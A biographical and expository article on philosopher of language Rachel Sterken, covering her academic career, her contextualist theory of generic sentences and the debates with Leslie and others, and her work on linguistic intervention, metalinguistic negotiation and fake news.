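# Rachel Sterken: philosopher of language, from generics to communication with AI

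## Training and academic posts in St Andrews, Oslo and Hong Kong

Rachel Katharine Sterken is a philosopher of language. She is an associate professor at the University of Hong Kong and chairs its philosophy department. Philosophers of language study how words get their meanings and how people use them to communicate. Sterken's early work concerns generics, sentences such as "tigers are striped" that generalise about a kind without specifying how many of its members fit. She has since written about deliberately changing words, speech and manipulation online, and conversation between people and AI systems.

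She took a B.Sc. at Toronto and an M.Sc. at Amsterdam. Her PhD is from both St Andrews and Oslo, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Full-time Teaching Staff*.

### Doctoral study at Arché

Sterken was a doctoral student from 2007 to 2013 at Arché, a philosophical research centre at the University of St Andrews in Scotland, according to Arché's *Placement information*. The centre dates from 1998. Its members work together on basic questions about language, mind, logic, mathematics, knowledge and the nature of reality, according to the university's *Centres and institutes*, and it trains postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers in these fields. Members do much of their work in groups, currently six, on topics ranging from medieval logic to feminist philosophy.

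She belonged to a project on context and truth that ran from 2008 to 2012. Arché's *Contextualism and Relativism* lists her as one of seven project students. The principal investigator was Herman Cappelen, a philosopher of language and later her colleague in Oslo and Hong Kong. By August 2010 the team had held more than 70 seminars and received more than 40 visitors. It ran some events jointly with the Centre for the Study of Mind in Nature (CSMN) in Oslo.

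On 24 June 2013 the University of St Andrews announced in *Congratulations Dr Sterken!* that she had passed her viva, the oral examination for a British doctorate. Her thesis was titled *Generics in Context: Generalisation, Context and Communication*. In the closing note of her article *Generics in Context* (2015), she thanks audiences at Arché and the CSMN, and several people from the Arché project, including Cappelen, Derek Ball, Josh Dever and Torfinn Huvenes.

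### Meaning and context

The Arché project's dispute is hard to follow without knowing a few terms, which Sterken also uses in her later work.

Semantics is the study of what linguistic expressions mean, and pragmatics is the study of what speakers do with them, particularly what they convey beyond the literal meaning. Suppose a man asks a friend to stay for another drink and she answers, "I have an early train." Semantics covers the literal meaning of her sentence, which is about her travel plans. Pragmatics covers how she uses it to tell him she is going home, though no word in it means "no". In another context, she could use the same sentence to ask to borrow an alarm clock.

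A sentence is context-sensitive if what a speaker says by uttering it depends on the situation. A teacher who says "Maria is tall" may be right if she is comparing Maria with the other eight-year-olds in the class. A basketball coach who says the same thing while comparing Maria with his team would be wrong, because he is using a different standard of comparison, even though Maria's height is the same.

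A sentence can seem true in one setting and false in another without having a context-sensitive meaning. Sterken lists other possible explanations: the sentence may be ambiguous, people may misjudge whether it is true, or the variation may belong to pragmatics. Anyone who claims that an expression's meaning is context-sensitive has to rule these out.

The least controversial cases are indexicals, expressions such as "I" and "now" that get their content from the context of utterance. If Anna leaves a voice message saying "I'm leaving now", "I" stands for Anna and "now" for the moment she speaks. If Ben had recorded the same words an hour later, "I" would have stood for Ben and "now" for that later time. Indexicals also behave distinctively in reports. Ben cannot pass on Anna's message by saying, "Anna said that I'm leaving now." He has to change "I", and probably "now" as well.

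How far context-sensitivity reaches beyond such cases was the question before the Arché group. Take two diners, one of whom calls a sauce delicious while the other denies it. A contextualist can hold that each diner is talking about his or her own standard of taste. Their claims then have different contents, and neither diner need be mistaken. A relativist holds that the diners really do contradict each other, but that the truth of the disputed claim depends on the standards of whoever is assessing it. According to an invariantist, the sentence has the same content in both mouths and its truth does not shift with the assessor, so that any variation lies in what the diners convey by uttering it. (Some invariantists about knowledge take a further line: whether a person counts as knowing something depends partly on her own practical interests.)

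Each of these positions faces problems, which Arché set out to examine. Contextualists have trouble explaining why two people seem to disagree, because people who are talking about different standards are not contradicting each other. They also have to explain why a third person can report the first diner in the diner's own words ("she said that the sauce is delicious"), since this kind of report fails with "I". Relativists have to explain what truth is if it can vary with the assessor. Invariantists need a pragmatic explanation of all the examples that made contextualism attractive. A larger worry behind the debate was that context might affect what is literally said almost everywhere in language, as some philosophers think. A systematic theory of meaning would then have to be far more elaborate than anyone had planned, if it were possible at all. Generics were among the constructions the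 project planned to examine, together with conditionals, tense, belief reports and adjectives like "tall".

If an expression's content shifts with context, something must determine which content it has on a given occasion. Metasemantics is the study of what that something is. Suppose a customer in a bakery says "I'll take that one" with the rye loaf in mind, but points at the wheat. A semantic theory of "that" can be as short as "the word picks out an object in the context". A metasemantic theory has to settle which loaf she asked for, and whether the answer depends on her intention, her gesture, or what an attentive baker would reasonably take her to intend. The question also arises for words with a stable meaning. For example, the past usage of a whole community may be what makes "rye" the word for rye. Sterken relies on this division between semantics and metasemantics in her account of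 generics, where she assigns to metasemantics much of the complexity that other theorists had built into semantics.

### Oslo and ConceptLab

According to Arché, Sterken's first post after her doctorate was as a teaching and research fellow at the University of Oslo. She later became an associate professor there. Her Oslo staff page lists her fields as philosophy of language, philosophy of mind and metaphysics, with connections to social and feminist philosophy and some interdisciplinary empirical work.

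In Oslo she also co-directed ConceptLab, a research centre with funding from the Research Council of Norway. The money came through a scheme called Toppforsk ("top research"), as the funding note to *Generics and metalinguistic negotiation* shows. Her University of Hong Kong biography names her fellow directors as Cappelen, Øystein Linnebo, who works on logic and the philosophy of mathematics, and Camilla Serck-Hanssen, a Kant scholar. Her Oslo staff page lists her only as a research affiliate, which may reflect a different stage of her involvement.

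ConceptLab studied conceptual engineering, which means assessing and deliberately improving concepts or the meanings of words. Philosophers have traditionally asked what a concept such as knowledge or freedom is. Conceptual engineers also ask whether it is a good concept to have and, if not, what people should replace it with.

*The Philosophers' Magazine* has used the familiar example of "marriage" to show why the subject matters politically. Opponents of gay marriage often argued that it was a contradiction in terms, because "marriage" had always meant a union between a man and a woman. One reply is that they had the history of the word wrong. A more ambitious reply is that even if they had the history right, it doesn't settle the matter, because what marriage is depends partly on the social norms a community commits itself to, and not only on how its members have used the word so far.

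That second reply belongs to metasemantics, and it shows why somebody trained in one field might move into the other. If past usage alone fixed a word's meaning, a campaigner who used "marriage" in a new way would be misusing it until enough people copied her. If present norms and commitments also help fix it, she may have grounds for her use before general usage has changed. How much control anyone has over this process is a separate question, since a person can decide to use a word differently without being able to decide what it will mean when other people use it.

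### The move to Hong Kong and the Norwegian project

In May 2020 Leiter Reports, a blog with news of the philosophy profession, reported in *Sterken from Oslo to Hong Kong* that Sterken had accepted an associate professorship at the University of Hong Kong, starting that summer. Cappelen moved there too and now holds a chair in the same department.

On 1 August 2020 Sterken became principal investigator of "Meaning and Communication in the Information Age", a project with funding from the Research Council of Norway that ran until 31 July 2024. Her collaborators were Jessica Pepp of Uppsala University, Eliot Michaelson of King's College London and Fintan Mallory of the University of Oslo.

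The project took its direction from a thesis that its members called Revisionism. The University of Oslo's *About the project* describes this as the view that information technology and AI have substantially changed the nature of linguistic meaning and communication, so that many existing concepts and theories need revision. The Research Council of Norway also gives a weaker version, in which the new technology has at least revealed that meaning and communication "are not as we thought". On the first version, the older theories might still be true of two people talking face to face, whereas on the weaker version they were wrong about those conversations too. The project treated Revisionism as a serious possibility, without assuming it was correct, and set out to develop models that would fit it.

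Six research questions followed:

- What do hashtags and hyperlinks mean, as devices for referring to something or for picking up something already mentioned, as a pronoun does?
- What are the felicity conditions of new kinds of speech act online? (A speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as promising, and its felicity conditions are what must hold for it to come off. "I pronounce you married" has no effect unless the speaker has the authority.)
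- How should philosophers account for the content of "speech" that bots and AI systems produce?
- How has digital communication altered existing speech acts, such as assertion?
- Are the current notions of utterance, context and discourse adequate online, and can they still do their job in the semantics of indexicals?
- Can bots and AI systems lie or mislead?

The project grew out of the older debates about context, as the fifth question shows. Anna's "now" caused no difficulty in a voice message to one friend. If she writes "the shop is open now" in a public post and strangers read it three days later, it is less clear whether the relevant context is hers or theirs. The word "I" in a chatbot's output is harder still, because a theory on which "I" refers to whoever is speaking presupposes that there is a speaker. The Research Council also saw practical consequences for responsibility for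 online speech and for identifying and regulating deceptive communication.

The University of Hong Kong's grant records list Sterken as principal investigator of a 48-month project called "New Frontiers of Speech: Linguistic Meaning and Communication in the Information Age" (the records misprint "Frontiers" as "Prontiers"). The grant came from the University of Oslo, and the starting date is the same as this project's. It is almost certainly the same project under a longer title.

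Two other grants used the name. The first, "Remaking Philosophy of Language for the Information Age", was an earlier Norwegian grant for building a research network. The Research Council of Norway reports that the network concentrated on lying, silencing, the foundations of meaning, meaning change and authorship. It held three workshops, published two articles on fake news and submitted five applications for further funding. The second grant funded a Swedish project with the subtitle "Philosophy of Language in the Information Age", which Pepp led from 2020 to 2022, according to Uppsala University's profile *Jessica Pepp*. Its starting point was close to that of the Norwegian project. Uppsala University's *New Frontiers of Speech* describes a hypothesis that notions such as communicative intention, context of use and mutual knowledge may need substantial rethinking or replacement. The project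 divided its work into semantics, metasemantics and pragmatics.

### Current posts

In Hong Kong, Sterken helps run a second ConceptLab, which brings together researchers on conceptual engineering from different countries for seminars and more narrowly focused joint projects. She is also a principal investigator of the AI & Humanity Lab, a research group on the philosophy of AI. According to the lab's *People* page, Cappelen is its director, and his interests include AI, conceptual engineering and the foundations of political discourse. Several others in the philosophy department work on AI, including Simon Goldstein, who studies AI safety, and Boris Babic, who studies the law and ethics of AI.

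Sterken's Hong Kong biography adds alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend), explainable AI, and the philosophy of virtual and augmented reality to the fields she listed in Oslo. The department's staff list still gives only philosophy of language, philosophy of mind and metaphysics.

Her administrative duties have grown too. She chaired the advisory board for philosophy at Lingnan University, also in Hong Kong, from 2021 to 2024, according to the university's *Advisory Board for Philosophy Members List, 2021-2022*. Besides chairing her own department, she is associate dean (postgraduate) in the Faculty of Arts, according to *Rachel Sterken*, a profile by the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation.

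## Generic sentences and how context fixes their meaning

Sterken's doctoral thesis and early articles are about what it takes for a generic to be true, which nobody has managed to state. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about 1% of ticks carry it, and "lions have manes", although only adult males have them. But they reject "books are paperbacks", although over 80% of books are paperbacks, according to Sarah-Jane Leslie's *Generics Oversimplified* (2015).

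Perhaps speakers simply leave out a word such as "all" or "most", but none of the usual candidates fits.

| Sentence | Ordinary verdict | If it meant "all" | If it meant "most" | If it meant "some" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticks carry Lyme disease | True | False | False | True |
| Lions have manes | True | False | False | True |
| Books are paperbacks | False | False | True | True |

A different minimum percentage would not help, since any minimum low enough to make the sentence about ticks true would make the one about paperbacks true too. People also accept "ducks lay eggs" and reject "ducks are female", although every duck that lays eggs is female.

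Most theorists have concluded that true generics have something in common other than a numerical threshold. Some propose that generics describe what is normal for a kind, others that they concern probabilities. Sterken calls the idea behind these proposals the Assumption of Unity and rejects it. In her view, there is no such phenomenon as genericity. She accepts that generics are meaningful and that many are true, but thinks the generalisations people express with them have nothing distinctive in common. If she is right, the search for a theory of genericity has been a mistake, and a theory of generics should start from the variation between them.

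### Gen as an indexical

Many linguists suppose that a generic contains an unpronounced quantifier called Gen. In "usually, tigers are striped", the word "usually" connects tigers with being striped and indicates how regular the connection is. Gen would have a similar function in "tigers are striped".

An adverb such as "always" specifies how many cases a sentence covers (its force) and which sort of cases count (its restriction). "Always" covers all cases, and only actual ones count. Sterken proposes that Gen is an indexical, closer to "that" than to "always", and that the context of utterance supplies both its force and its restriction.

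Sterken illustrates a change in force with "Lottery tickets are losers". The sentence sounds false in a newspaper advertisement, where it seems to require that every ticket loses, but true from someone warning a friend not to waste money, because most tickets do lose. She illustrates a change in restriction with two different sentences. "Annie handles the mail from Antarctica" can be true of Annie's job even if no such mail has ever arrived, while "barns around here are red" is about actual barns.

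What fills in the two parts on a given occasion is a question for metasemantics. Sterken borrows an answer from the philosopher Jeffrey King, who developed it for words like "that". Gen expresses a particular generalisation if two conditions hold:

- The speaker intends Gen to express that generalisation.
- A competent, attentive and reasonable hearer who knew the common ground (the information that the participants take to be shared) would recognise the intention.

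King's account implies that when the customer has the rye loaf in mind but points at the wheat, "that one" picks out neither loaf, because no attentive baker could tell what he meant. The semantics of Gen can then be as short as the semantics of "that". Theorists had written normality, probability and other notions into the meaning of generics, but on this view those notions at most help a hearer work out what a speaker intends.

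Sterken allows a speaker to intend a whole range of generalisations with a generic sentence, provided the hearer can follow well enough. Someone who is asked what Norwegians look like and answers "Norwegians have blue eyes" may mean that blue eyes are characteristic of Norwegians, that they are typical, or that a significant number of Norwegians have them, and may never have chosen between these. Sterken counts this looseness as evidence for her view, because it would not arise if Gen had one definite meaning.

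### One sentence in two contexts

Her favourite example comes from Bernhard Nickel, another theorist of generics. Dobermans are born with floppy ears, which breeders cut to make them pointed. The example places the sentence "Dobermans have floppy ears" in two settings.

A biologist explains that some breeds evolved to rely on hearing and have pointed ears, whereas Dobermans rely on smell. She adds that this is why Dobermans have floppy ears. Her listeners know she is talking about evolved traits, so they can take her to be generalising about Dobermans as they are without the breeders' intervention, and her sentence seems true.

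A dog breeder comparing how different breeds look says that Labradors have floppy ears but Dobermans don't. His listeners take him to be generalising about how Dobermans actually look, and most Dobermans have had their ears cut. In this conversation, "Dobermans have floppy ears" therefore seems false.

The dogs and the words are the same in both cases, and no one would report that the biologist and the breeder disagree about whether Dobermans have floppy ears. Sterken treats this as a sign of context-sensitivity, using a test that Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne devised.

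She then argues against the rival explanations. In her view, generics are not simply ambiguous, because "cabs are yellow, but they are not yellow" sounds like a contradiction. If "cabs are yellow" had one reading about regulations and another about the cabs on the street, we should be able to hear the longer sentence as consistent. The word "floppy" does not explain the difference between the two conversations either, because "those Dobermans have floppy ears", said of particular Dobermans with cut ears, is false in both.

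To show that Gen is the source of the shift, Sterken replaces it with adverbs of similar meaning. Her informants judged "Typically, Dobermans have floppy ears" false in both contexts, and did the same for the versions with "generally" and "normally". If the shift in the generic came from an unspoken implication, or from the usual ways in which context narrows down a quantifier, these sentences should have shifted too.

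Critics have challenged this last test. Pasi Valtonen, in *Rearticulated Psychological View of Generics and Worldly Truthmakers*, agrees about "typically" but is inclined to think that Dobermans "normally" do have floppy ears, when nobody interferes with them. Mahrad Almotahari, in *Generic Cognition*, objects that the adverb closest to the generic need not be the same in both conversations. He suggests "sometimes" for the biologist and "conventionally" for the breeder, and the verdicts do change with those adverbs. Sterken admits that her test is fallible and that people's intuitions about such adverbs are not robust. These objections don't dispute that the generic itself shifts, but they weaken her reason for attributing the shift to Gen.

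Another worry is that her theory is too permissive. If Gen can express almost any generalisation, "primes are odd" could apparently mean "generally, primes are odd", which is true because 2 is the only exception. Yet "primes are odd" usually sounds false. Sterken replies that people usually discuss primes in mathematical settings, where the standards are strict and the force of Gen is close to "every". In a looser setting, such as helping a student find the primes among the numbers on a blackboard, the sentence can be true. She adds that philosophers who study "every" or "tall" also lack a full account of how context narrows the meaning of those words, so she is no worse off than they are. That is a fair reply, but her theory still seldom predicts which generics people will accept, because someone first has to work out what the speaker meant.

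### Whether Gen exists

David Liebesman, another philosopher of language, thinks that theories of Gen have failed because there is no such thing. On his view, "tigers are striped" has a simple structure, in which a speaker attributes stripes to a kind, the tiger. He points out that no known language has a pronounced word for Gen.

Valtonen sets out a well-known argument by Leslie against him. If "cats lick themselves" attributed a property to the kind, one cat licking another would make it true, since a member of the kind would have licked a member of the kind. But the sentence means that each cat licks itself, and a quantifier like Gen can capture this by linking "cats" and "themselves" case by case.

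Sterken defended Gen against the kind view in 2016. In *Generics in Context* she had already argued that the view has difficulty with context-sensitivity, and that generics share many grammatical features with sentences containing explicit quantifiers. She had also argued that if Gen is an indexical, its silence is unsurprising. Language seems to contain other silent elements whose content varies. For example, when a host announces that "every beer is in the bucket", something has to limit "every beer" to the beers at the party, but no word in the sentence does.

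Almotahari finds this unconvincing as an explanation, because "I", "that" and many other indexicals are pronounced. He quotes Sterken's admission in the 2016 paper that "no one has a good story" about why the other silent elements are silent. The admission leaves her without an explanation, but it also somewhat weakens Liebesman's argument, since silence would count equally against elements that many theorists accept.

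### The dispute with Leslie

Leslie's influential psychological alternative is that people have a primitive, default way of generalising about kinds, which is quick, effortless and innate, and that generics express these generalisations. Children use generics by age two, before they use explicit quantifiers. In experiments by Leslie and Susan Gelman, both preschoolers and adults tended to recall quantified statements as generics. Leslie can also explain why Gen is silent, since speakers don't need a word to mark the default way of generalising.

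She gives conditions for the truth of a generic, which depend on the feature in question:

- If the feature concerns a characteristic aspect of the kind, such as how an animal reproduces, some members must have it.
- If it is striking, such as carrying a dangerous disease, some members must have it and the others must be disposed to have it.
- Otherwise, almost all members must have it.

In every case the exceptions must be "negative", meaning that they merely lack the feature. A lioness is a negative exception to "lions have manes" because she lacks a mane. A positive exception has an equally memorable alternative instead. A hardback is a positive exception to "books are paperbacks" because it has a different kind of cover.

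*Leslie on generics* (Sterken 2015) raises three objections. One is that the conditions have systematic counterexamples. "Mammals give birth to live young" seems true, but the platypus is a mammal that lays eggs, which clearly makes it a positive exception. "Insects carry the West Nile virus" also seems true to Sterken, although most insects have no disposition to carry it.

She also objects to Leslie's "disquotational" semantics for Gen, in which Leslie states what Gen contributes to a sentence by using Gen again, without analysing it into parts such as a force and a restriction. Sterken argues that this leaves nothing in Gen's meaning for context to fix, so Leslie cannot account for the Doberman case.

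Her remaining objection is that generics do not express primitive generalisations. If someone warns that mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus, a companion can sensibly reply, "That's not true. Almost none of them do." Sterken takes such exchanges as evidence that generics of this kind are generally not true, and that people who accept them are mistaken. Leslie would then lose some of her best evidence against rival theories, which struggle to explain why people accept the mosquito sentence.

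Valtonen defends a modified version of Leslie's view. He keeps the mosquito sentence as a true generic because people cannot tell infected mosquitoes from harmless ones, and so generalise about the whole kind. He no longer counts "sharks attack bathers" and "pit bulls maul children" as true generics, because he doubts that sharks or pit bulls have any such disposition. He reclassifies "birds fly" as a claim about most birds, so the exceptions do not make it false. He admits that he cannot explain the platypus case, and he takes no position on whether generics are context-sensitive.

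His defence depends on counting only true sentences as genuine generics. That would also exclude "Books are paperbacks", but a theory of generics has to explain why that sentence is false. He does not resolve Sterken's complaint about disagreement either. His well-informed speaker answers the mosquito warning with "That's true" and Sterken's answers "That's not true", and both replies sound natural.

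Almotahari makes the more ambitious argument that Leslie's view already implies context-sensitivity, because what counts as a positive exception depends on what people find vivid and memorable. In most conversations, "peacocks have blue tails" means that their tails are blue rather than, say, green or purple, and nobody is thinking of the females' dull brown tails. Among people who study the females, the brown tails might count, and the sentence could then be false. Similarly, he argues that most people outside Oceania do not find the platypus memorable enough to matter. A small group of specialists he spoke to objected to both "mammals lay eggs" and "mammals give birth to live young".

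Almotahari also excludes some of Sterken's evidence. In one case, two friends want the social security numbers of their party guests to add up to an even number, and one remarks that "Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers". Sterken's informants accepted this, given that all the justices had even numbers. Almotahari thinks "Supreme Court justices" is short for "all the justices" here and refers only to the present ones, so the remark is not a generic. The Doberman example is harder for him, since both speakers are talking about the breed as a whole. He suggests that the biologist means "naturally have", and that the breeder is using "Doberman" for dogs that meet the show standard.

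If Almotahari is right, Sterken was correct that the meaning of generics shifts with context but wrong that Leslie's theory cannot allow for it. He has to show that a fast and rather crude mental system can keep track of what is memorable in a conversation, and he acknowledges he has not settled this.

Almotahari also disputes Sterken's explanation of why children learn generics early. She had argued that Gen has no fixed meaning to learn, so children only need to be able to generalise and to read other people's intentions, which they begin to do at 9 to 12 months. He answers that filling in the force of Gen should require understanding statements about all or most members of a kind, and two-year-olds understand generics but not yet these statements. The facts about acquisition are also disputed. A review that Sterken co-wrote cites Kirkpatrick (2024), who argues that children follow a similar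 path with many other expressions.

Mark Bowker questions the evidence that started the argument. He argues that people judge whether sentences are true by heuristics, which context can affect without affecting the truth. People similarly judge whether a ring is gold by its colour and hallmark, and a brass ring with a false hallmark can fool them. In a 1984 experiment by Gabrielcik and Fazio, participants primed with words containing the letter T gave higher estimates of how common T is compared with S, though the letters' actual frequency in English had not changed. A dog show might likewise make pointed ears so vivid that "Dobermans have floppy ears" seems false, even if its truth conditions are the same as in the biology class.

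Bowker builds on Leslie's account of how people judge generics, and he offers his explanation as one Sterken overlooked, without claiming to refute her. She could reply that her sentences with "typically" did not shift, but people may use a different shortcut for those. Sterken also thinks people's first judgments about mosquitoes are mistaken, so she needs a reason to trust their first judgments about Dobermans.

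The same idea is a problem for Leslie's theory. *Reconceptualising the Psychological Theory of Generics* (2024) argues that she takes people's judgments about generics at face value, and so cannot derive the meaning of generics from them. It recasts her whole theory as an account of how people make those judgments, which would leave open what generics mean.

### Generics and stereotypes

The dispute has practical importance because people often use generics to talk about social groups. Jennifer Saul notes in *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?* (2017) that many people, including philosophers, have come to blame generics in particular for helping to sustain social injustice. The main charge is that generics lead people to essentialise, that is, to treat a group's members as if they shared a hidden nature that makes them the way they are. Leslie and others have recommended using fewer generics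 about social groups, particularly when talking to children.

Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, in *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, review the evidence. Sterken is one of the four authors, with Eleonore Neufeld, Anne Bosse and Guillermo Del Pinal. They examine four ways in which generics are supposed to differ from sentences with explicit quantifiers:

- **Essentialism:** generics lead people to think that a group has an essence.
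- **Strikingness:** people accept a generic on less evidence if the feature is striking or dangerous.
- **Overgeneralisation:** people accept a false "all" statement when they accept the matching generic.
- **Asymmetry:** people accept a generic when relatively few members fit, but on hearing one they infer that many do.

Much of the evidence on essentialism comes from studies of "Zarpies", an invented group of people. Rhodes and colleagues (2012) gave adults and children aged three and four a picture book about them. Some participants' books used generics ("Zarpies sleep in tall trees"), while others' described individuals ("this Zarpie sleeps in tall trees"). The researchers then asked, for example, whether a Zarpie adopted by a non-Zarpie would take after its biological or its adoptive mother. Both adults and children essentialised more when the book used generics. In a further study,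 the researchers led some parents to think of Zarpies in essentialist terms, and these parents used more than twice as many generics about Zarpies when talking to their children.

Saul saw a flaw in this kind of design. A generic differs from a sentence about "this Zarpie" in more than one way, because it also suggests that the behaviour is common. That suggestion might cause the effect, in which case "many Zarpies" or "most Zarpies" would do just as much harm.

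Hoicka, Saul, Prouten, Whitehead and Sterken (2021) tested this by comparing how children and adults responded to generics and to sentences that signal a high proportion, such as "most Zarpies sleep in tall trees". They asked whether a new Zarpie would also sleep in tall trees, to measure generalising, and asked about a Zarpie child who grew up in a different environment, to measure essentialising. Neufeld and colleagues report that both kinds of sentence led participants to generalise, but neither led children or adults to essentialise more.

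The result is evidence against the claim that generics are specially harmful, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. If "most" also leads people to expect the same behaviour of the next group member they meet, replacing generics with "most" will do little to stop them from generalising. The experiment's conflict with the earlier studies, which did find essentialising, also remains unresolved.

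Part of the conflict may come from what researchers measure. Noyes and Keil (2019) told adults about an invented group called Vawns, then asked whether Vawns form a real kind, so that a fact about one Vawn is probably true of others. They also asked about essence, for example whether something internal causes Vawns to behave as they do. Generics had a large effect on the answers about kinds and a small one on those about essence. In other experiments, generics prompted essentialist thinking when the feature was biological, as in "men grow beards", but not reliably when it was cultural or social. Neufeld and colleagues warn that some researchers would draw the line between kind and essence differently, which would change what such results show.

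They accept that generics can lead to essentialism, but doubt that the generic form is the cause. The sentence's content and the listener's background beliefs matter, and other kinds of sentences can have the same effect. Someone who hears that "girls play with dolls" may attribute this to the nature of girls, but could also explain it by the fact that toy shops stock dolls in the girls' section.

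## Changing words, fake news and manipulation by machines

From about 2018 to 2023, Sterken wrote about people who try to change language to remedy the harm it does, and then about fake news and machines that influence their users. She did much of this work with Jessica Pepp and Eliot Michaelson, her collaborators on the Norwegian project. She also edited the *Routledge Handbook of Social and Political Philosophy of Language* (2021) with Justin Khoo. According to PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, its 24 chapters examine how language and social and political life shape each other.

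### Linguistic interventions

For centuries people did not count it as "rape" when a husband forced his wife to have sex. In *Linguistic Intervention and Transformative Communicative Disruptions* (2019), Sterken uses "rape" as an example of a word whose meaning needed to change. A language can also contain words it would be better without, such as slurs, or lack words that people need. People who were sexually harassed at work, for example, once had no name for what was happening to them.

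Sterken uses the term "linguistic intervention" for a deliberate, strategic attempt to change which words and meanings are in circulation. Institutions sometimes attempt this. The US Republican Party, for example, largely succeeded in replacing "tax cut" with "tax relief". But she concentrates on changes that ordinary speakers start, and she counts the change in the meaning of "rape" as one of them.

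Someone who attempts an intervention wants the whole community to use a word differently from then on. That is more ambitious than a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which speakers argue, often tacitly, about what a word should mean. If two cooks taste the same chilli and disagree about whether it is spicy, they may only be settling how to use "spicy" while they make dinner.

A reformer can do this openly, by saying what she thinks "rape" should mean and why. Sterken is more interested in a reformer who uses a word as if it already had the new meaning, although she knows that it doesn't and that her hearer is unaware of her project. Imagine a campaigner in the days when "rape" excluded marriage, who says of a neighbour, "He raped his wife." Many of her hearers would have thought this false, or wondered what she could mean. (The campaigner is only an illustration, since the chapter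 does not trace how the meaning of "rape" changed.)

The chapter's main example starts from the philosopher Sally Haslanger's proposal that a woman is, roughly, someone whom society subordinates because people take her to have the bodily features of a female. In the example, Amanda accepts this proposal and tells her friend Beau, "We need to get rid of women." She means that this kind of subordination has to end, but Beau thinks she wants to get rid of female people.

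Jennifer Saul had already argued in 2006 that such misunderstandings could cause serious confusion, and that this was a reason to resist Haslanger's proposal. If Amanda says that all women are subordinated by men, Saul argued, it is unclear what she has said. She may have said nothing, or she may have said one thing and Beau understood another.

Sterken strengthens this objection before answering it. The confusion can spread, because a friend who trusts Amanda may repeat her claims to people who have never heard of the new meaning. Amanda will also misreport others. If Donald Trump says his daughter Ivanka is not socially subordinated, Amanda can report him as saying that Ivanka is not a woman. She may even be lying to Beau, since she knows her sentence is false in the language they share. That depends on whether she intends him to believe it, and Sterken thinks the strategy needs her to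 intend this at first.

She answers that the confusion is useful. Beau's horror makes him stop and think, and he may ask what Amanda means by "woman". If he comes to understand the new meaning and sees it as an improvement, he can look back on the conversation and realise what she was trying to tell him. Sterken calls this transformative communicative disruption. A disruption is transformative only if the new meaning enables the hearer to think and say things he could not have thought or said before, and changes what he values. Someone who learned to apply "rape" to forced sex within marriage, for example, might have begun to see it as a crime rather than a private matter.

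She compares this with L. A. Paul's notion of a transformative experience, which teaches people something they could not have learned otherwise and changes their deepest preferences. But she leaves open whether every speaker goes through such a personal change. One conversation has little effect on a language, so the new meaning has to spread from speaker to speaker.

Hearers can intervene too. In another case from the chapter, Ben has just learned that his daughter is autistic and talks about "children with autism". His friend Sarah prefers "autistic person" because she sees autism as central to who someone is. She acts as if Ben had called autism an accidental feature of people and says she would have expected him to know better. Sterken admits that such uncharitable replies are harder to justify, but thinks they can drive a phrase out of use. A gentler example is a baby's outfit printed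 with "I love my mommies!", which suggests to passers-by that two women can be a child's parents.

Sterken thinks an intervention is justified if its likely benefits outweigh the breach of linguistic convention. The reformer must also have good reason to believe that her project has a fair chance of succeeding and that her speech will not seriously damage the language as a means of communication. Sterken compares the reformer to a teacher who tells pupils a simplified falsehood, expecting them to understand the full story later.

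But a teacher can usually correct the falsehood later, whereas Beau may never find out what Amanda meant. Sterken accepts that interventions can fail, mislead people for a long time, or leave reformers unable to get their message across. She offers no evidence about how often hearers reflect on a word and how often they decide that the speaker is confused or hostile. Her reply to Saul therefore shows that confusion can help reform, but it is a weaker defence of speaking covertly. A campaigner who explained why "rape" should cover forced sex within marriage would also have made people think about the word, without misleading them.

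### A dispute about Norwegians and pizza

Sterken returned to metalinguistic negotiation in *Generics and metalinguistic negotiation* (2023), written with David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell. They argue that Plunkett and Sundell's earlier account of such negotiation and Sterken's theory of generics support each other.

In one of their examples, a speaker says that Norwegians like pizza. Another replies that this is wrong because not all of them do, and mentions her own Norwegian cousin, who doesn't. Even if both speakers know exactly how many Norwegians like pizza, they can still disagree about how strong the generalisation should be. The second speaker wants it to mean "all", and the first wants something weaker.

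Sterken's theory predicts disputes like this because it makes the force of Gen, the unpronounced quantifier in a generic, depend on context. In her earlier account, context also restricts which cases Gen covers. The 2023 paper divides this restriction into two parts, so speakers can argue about two further matters. If someone replies that Norwegian babies don't like pizza, the issue is which Norwegians count. If someone objects that everybody likes pizza, the issue may be whether the sentence should pick out something special about Norwegians or merely describe them.

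In an example adapted from a 2013 tweet, a woman is explaining that society teaches men to interrupt women, and a man interrupts her to say, "Not ALL men." He treats her generalisation as if a single exception would refute it. Plunkett, Sterken and Sundell, who adapted the example, suggest that it is often easier to raise the standard a generic has to meet than to lower it again, so he can derail the conversation even if what she meant was true.

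Other theories of generics have more trouble with the case of the cousin. Some define generics by what is normal for a kind, which lets speakers argue about what counts as normal. But these theories usually keep the force of a generic fixed, partly to explain why people infer from "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety flies. Bernhard Nickel, who defends one of these theories, could reply that the second speaker is objecting to something the first only implied.

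On Leslie's theory, generics express an innate way of generalising that people have little or no control over, so there seems little point in negotiating. Leslie could say that the cousin's relative has mistaken the generic for a claim about all Norwegians, since experiments show that people overgeneralise in this way. Plunkett, Sterken and Sundell call this promising, but doubt that it could explain all the ways the conversation might continue.

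Liebesman, who denies that Gen exists, could read the dispute as being about whether Norwegians, as a kind, have the property of liking pizza. *Generics and metalinguistic negotiation* calls this reading forced, but its reply partly assumes that Plunkett and Sundell are right about similar disputes in law, ethics and politics. A reader who rejects their analysis of those disputes has less reason to accept it here.

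The paper's examples are also mostly invented, and the three acknowledge that finding out where such negotiations happen most often would take empirical work. Sterken's theory faces another difficulty: if Gen is so flexible, it is unclear why some uses of generics baffle people. The three answer that conventions in a particular setting can be rigid even when the meaning of Gen is flexible.

### What counts as fake news

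A linguistic intervention requires a speaker with a plan. Pepp, Michaelson and Sterken (2019), in *What's New about Fake News?*, argue that fake news can arise without anyone planning to deceive. They count a story as fake news if it meets three conditions:

- It spreads widely.
- The people who spread it treat it as the product of standard journalistic practices.
- It is not in fact the product of such practices.

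Journalistic practices include verifying information, being open about sources and staying independent of the people in the story. People can treat a story as news without believing it, for example by citing it in a political argument just because it embarrasses the other side. A fake news story can turn out to be true, because what makes it fake is how it came about.

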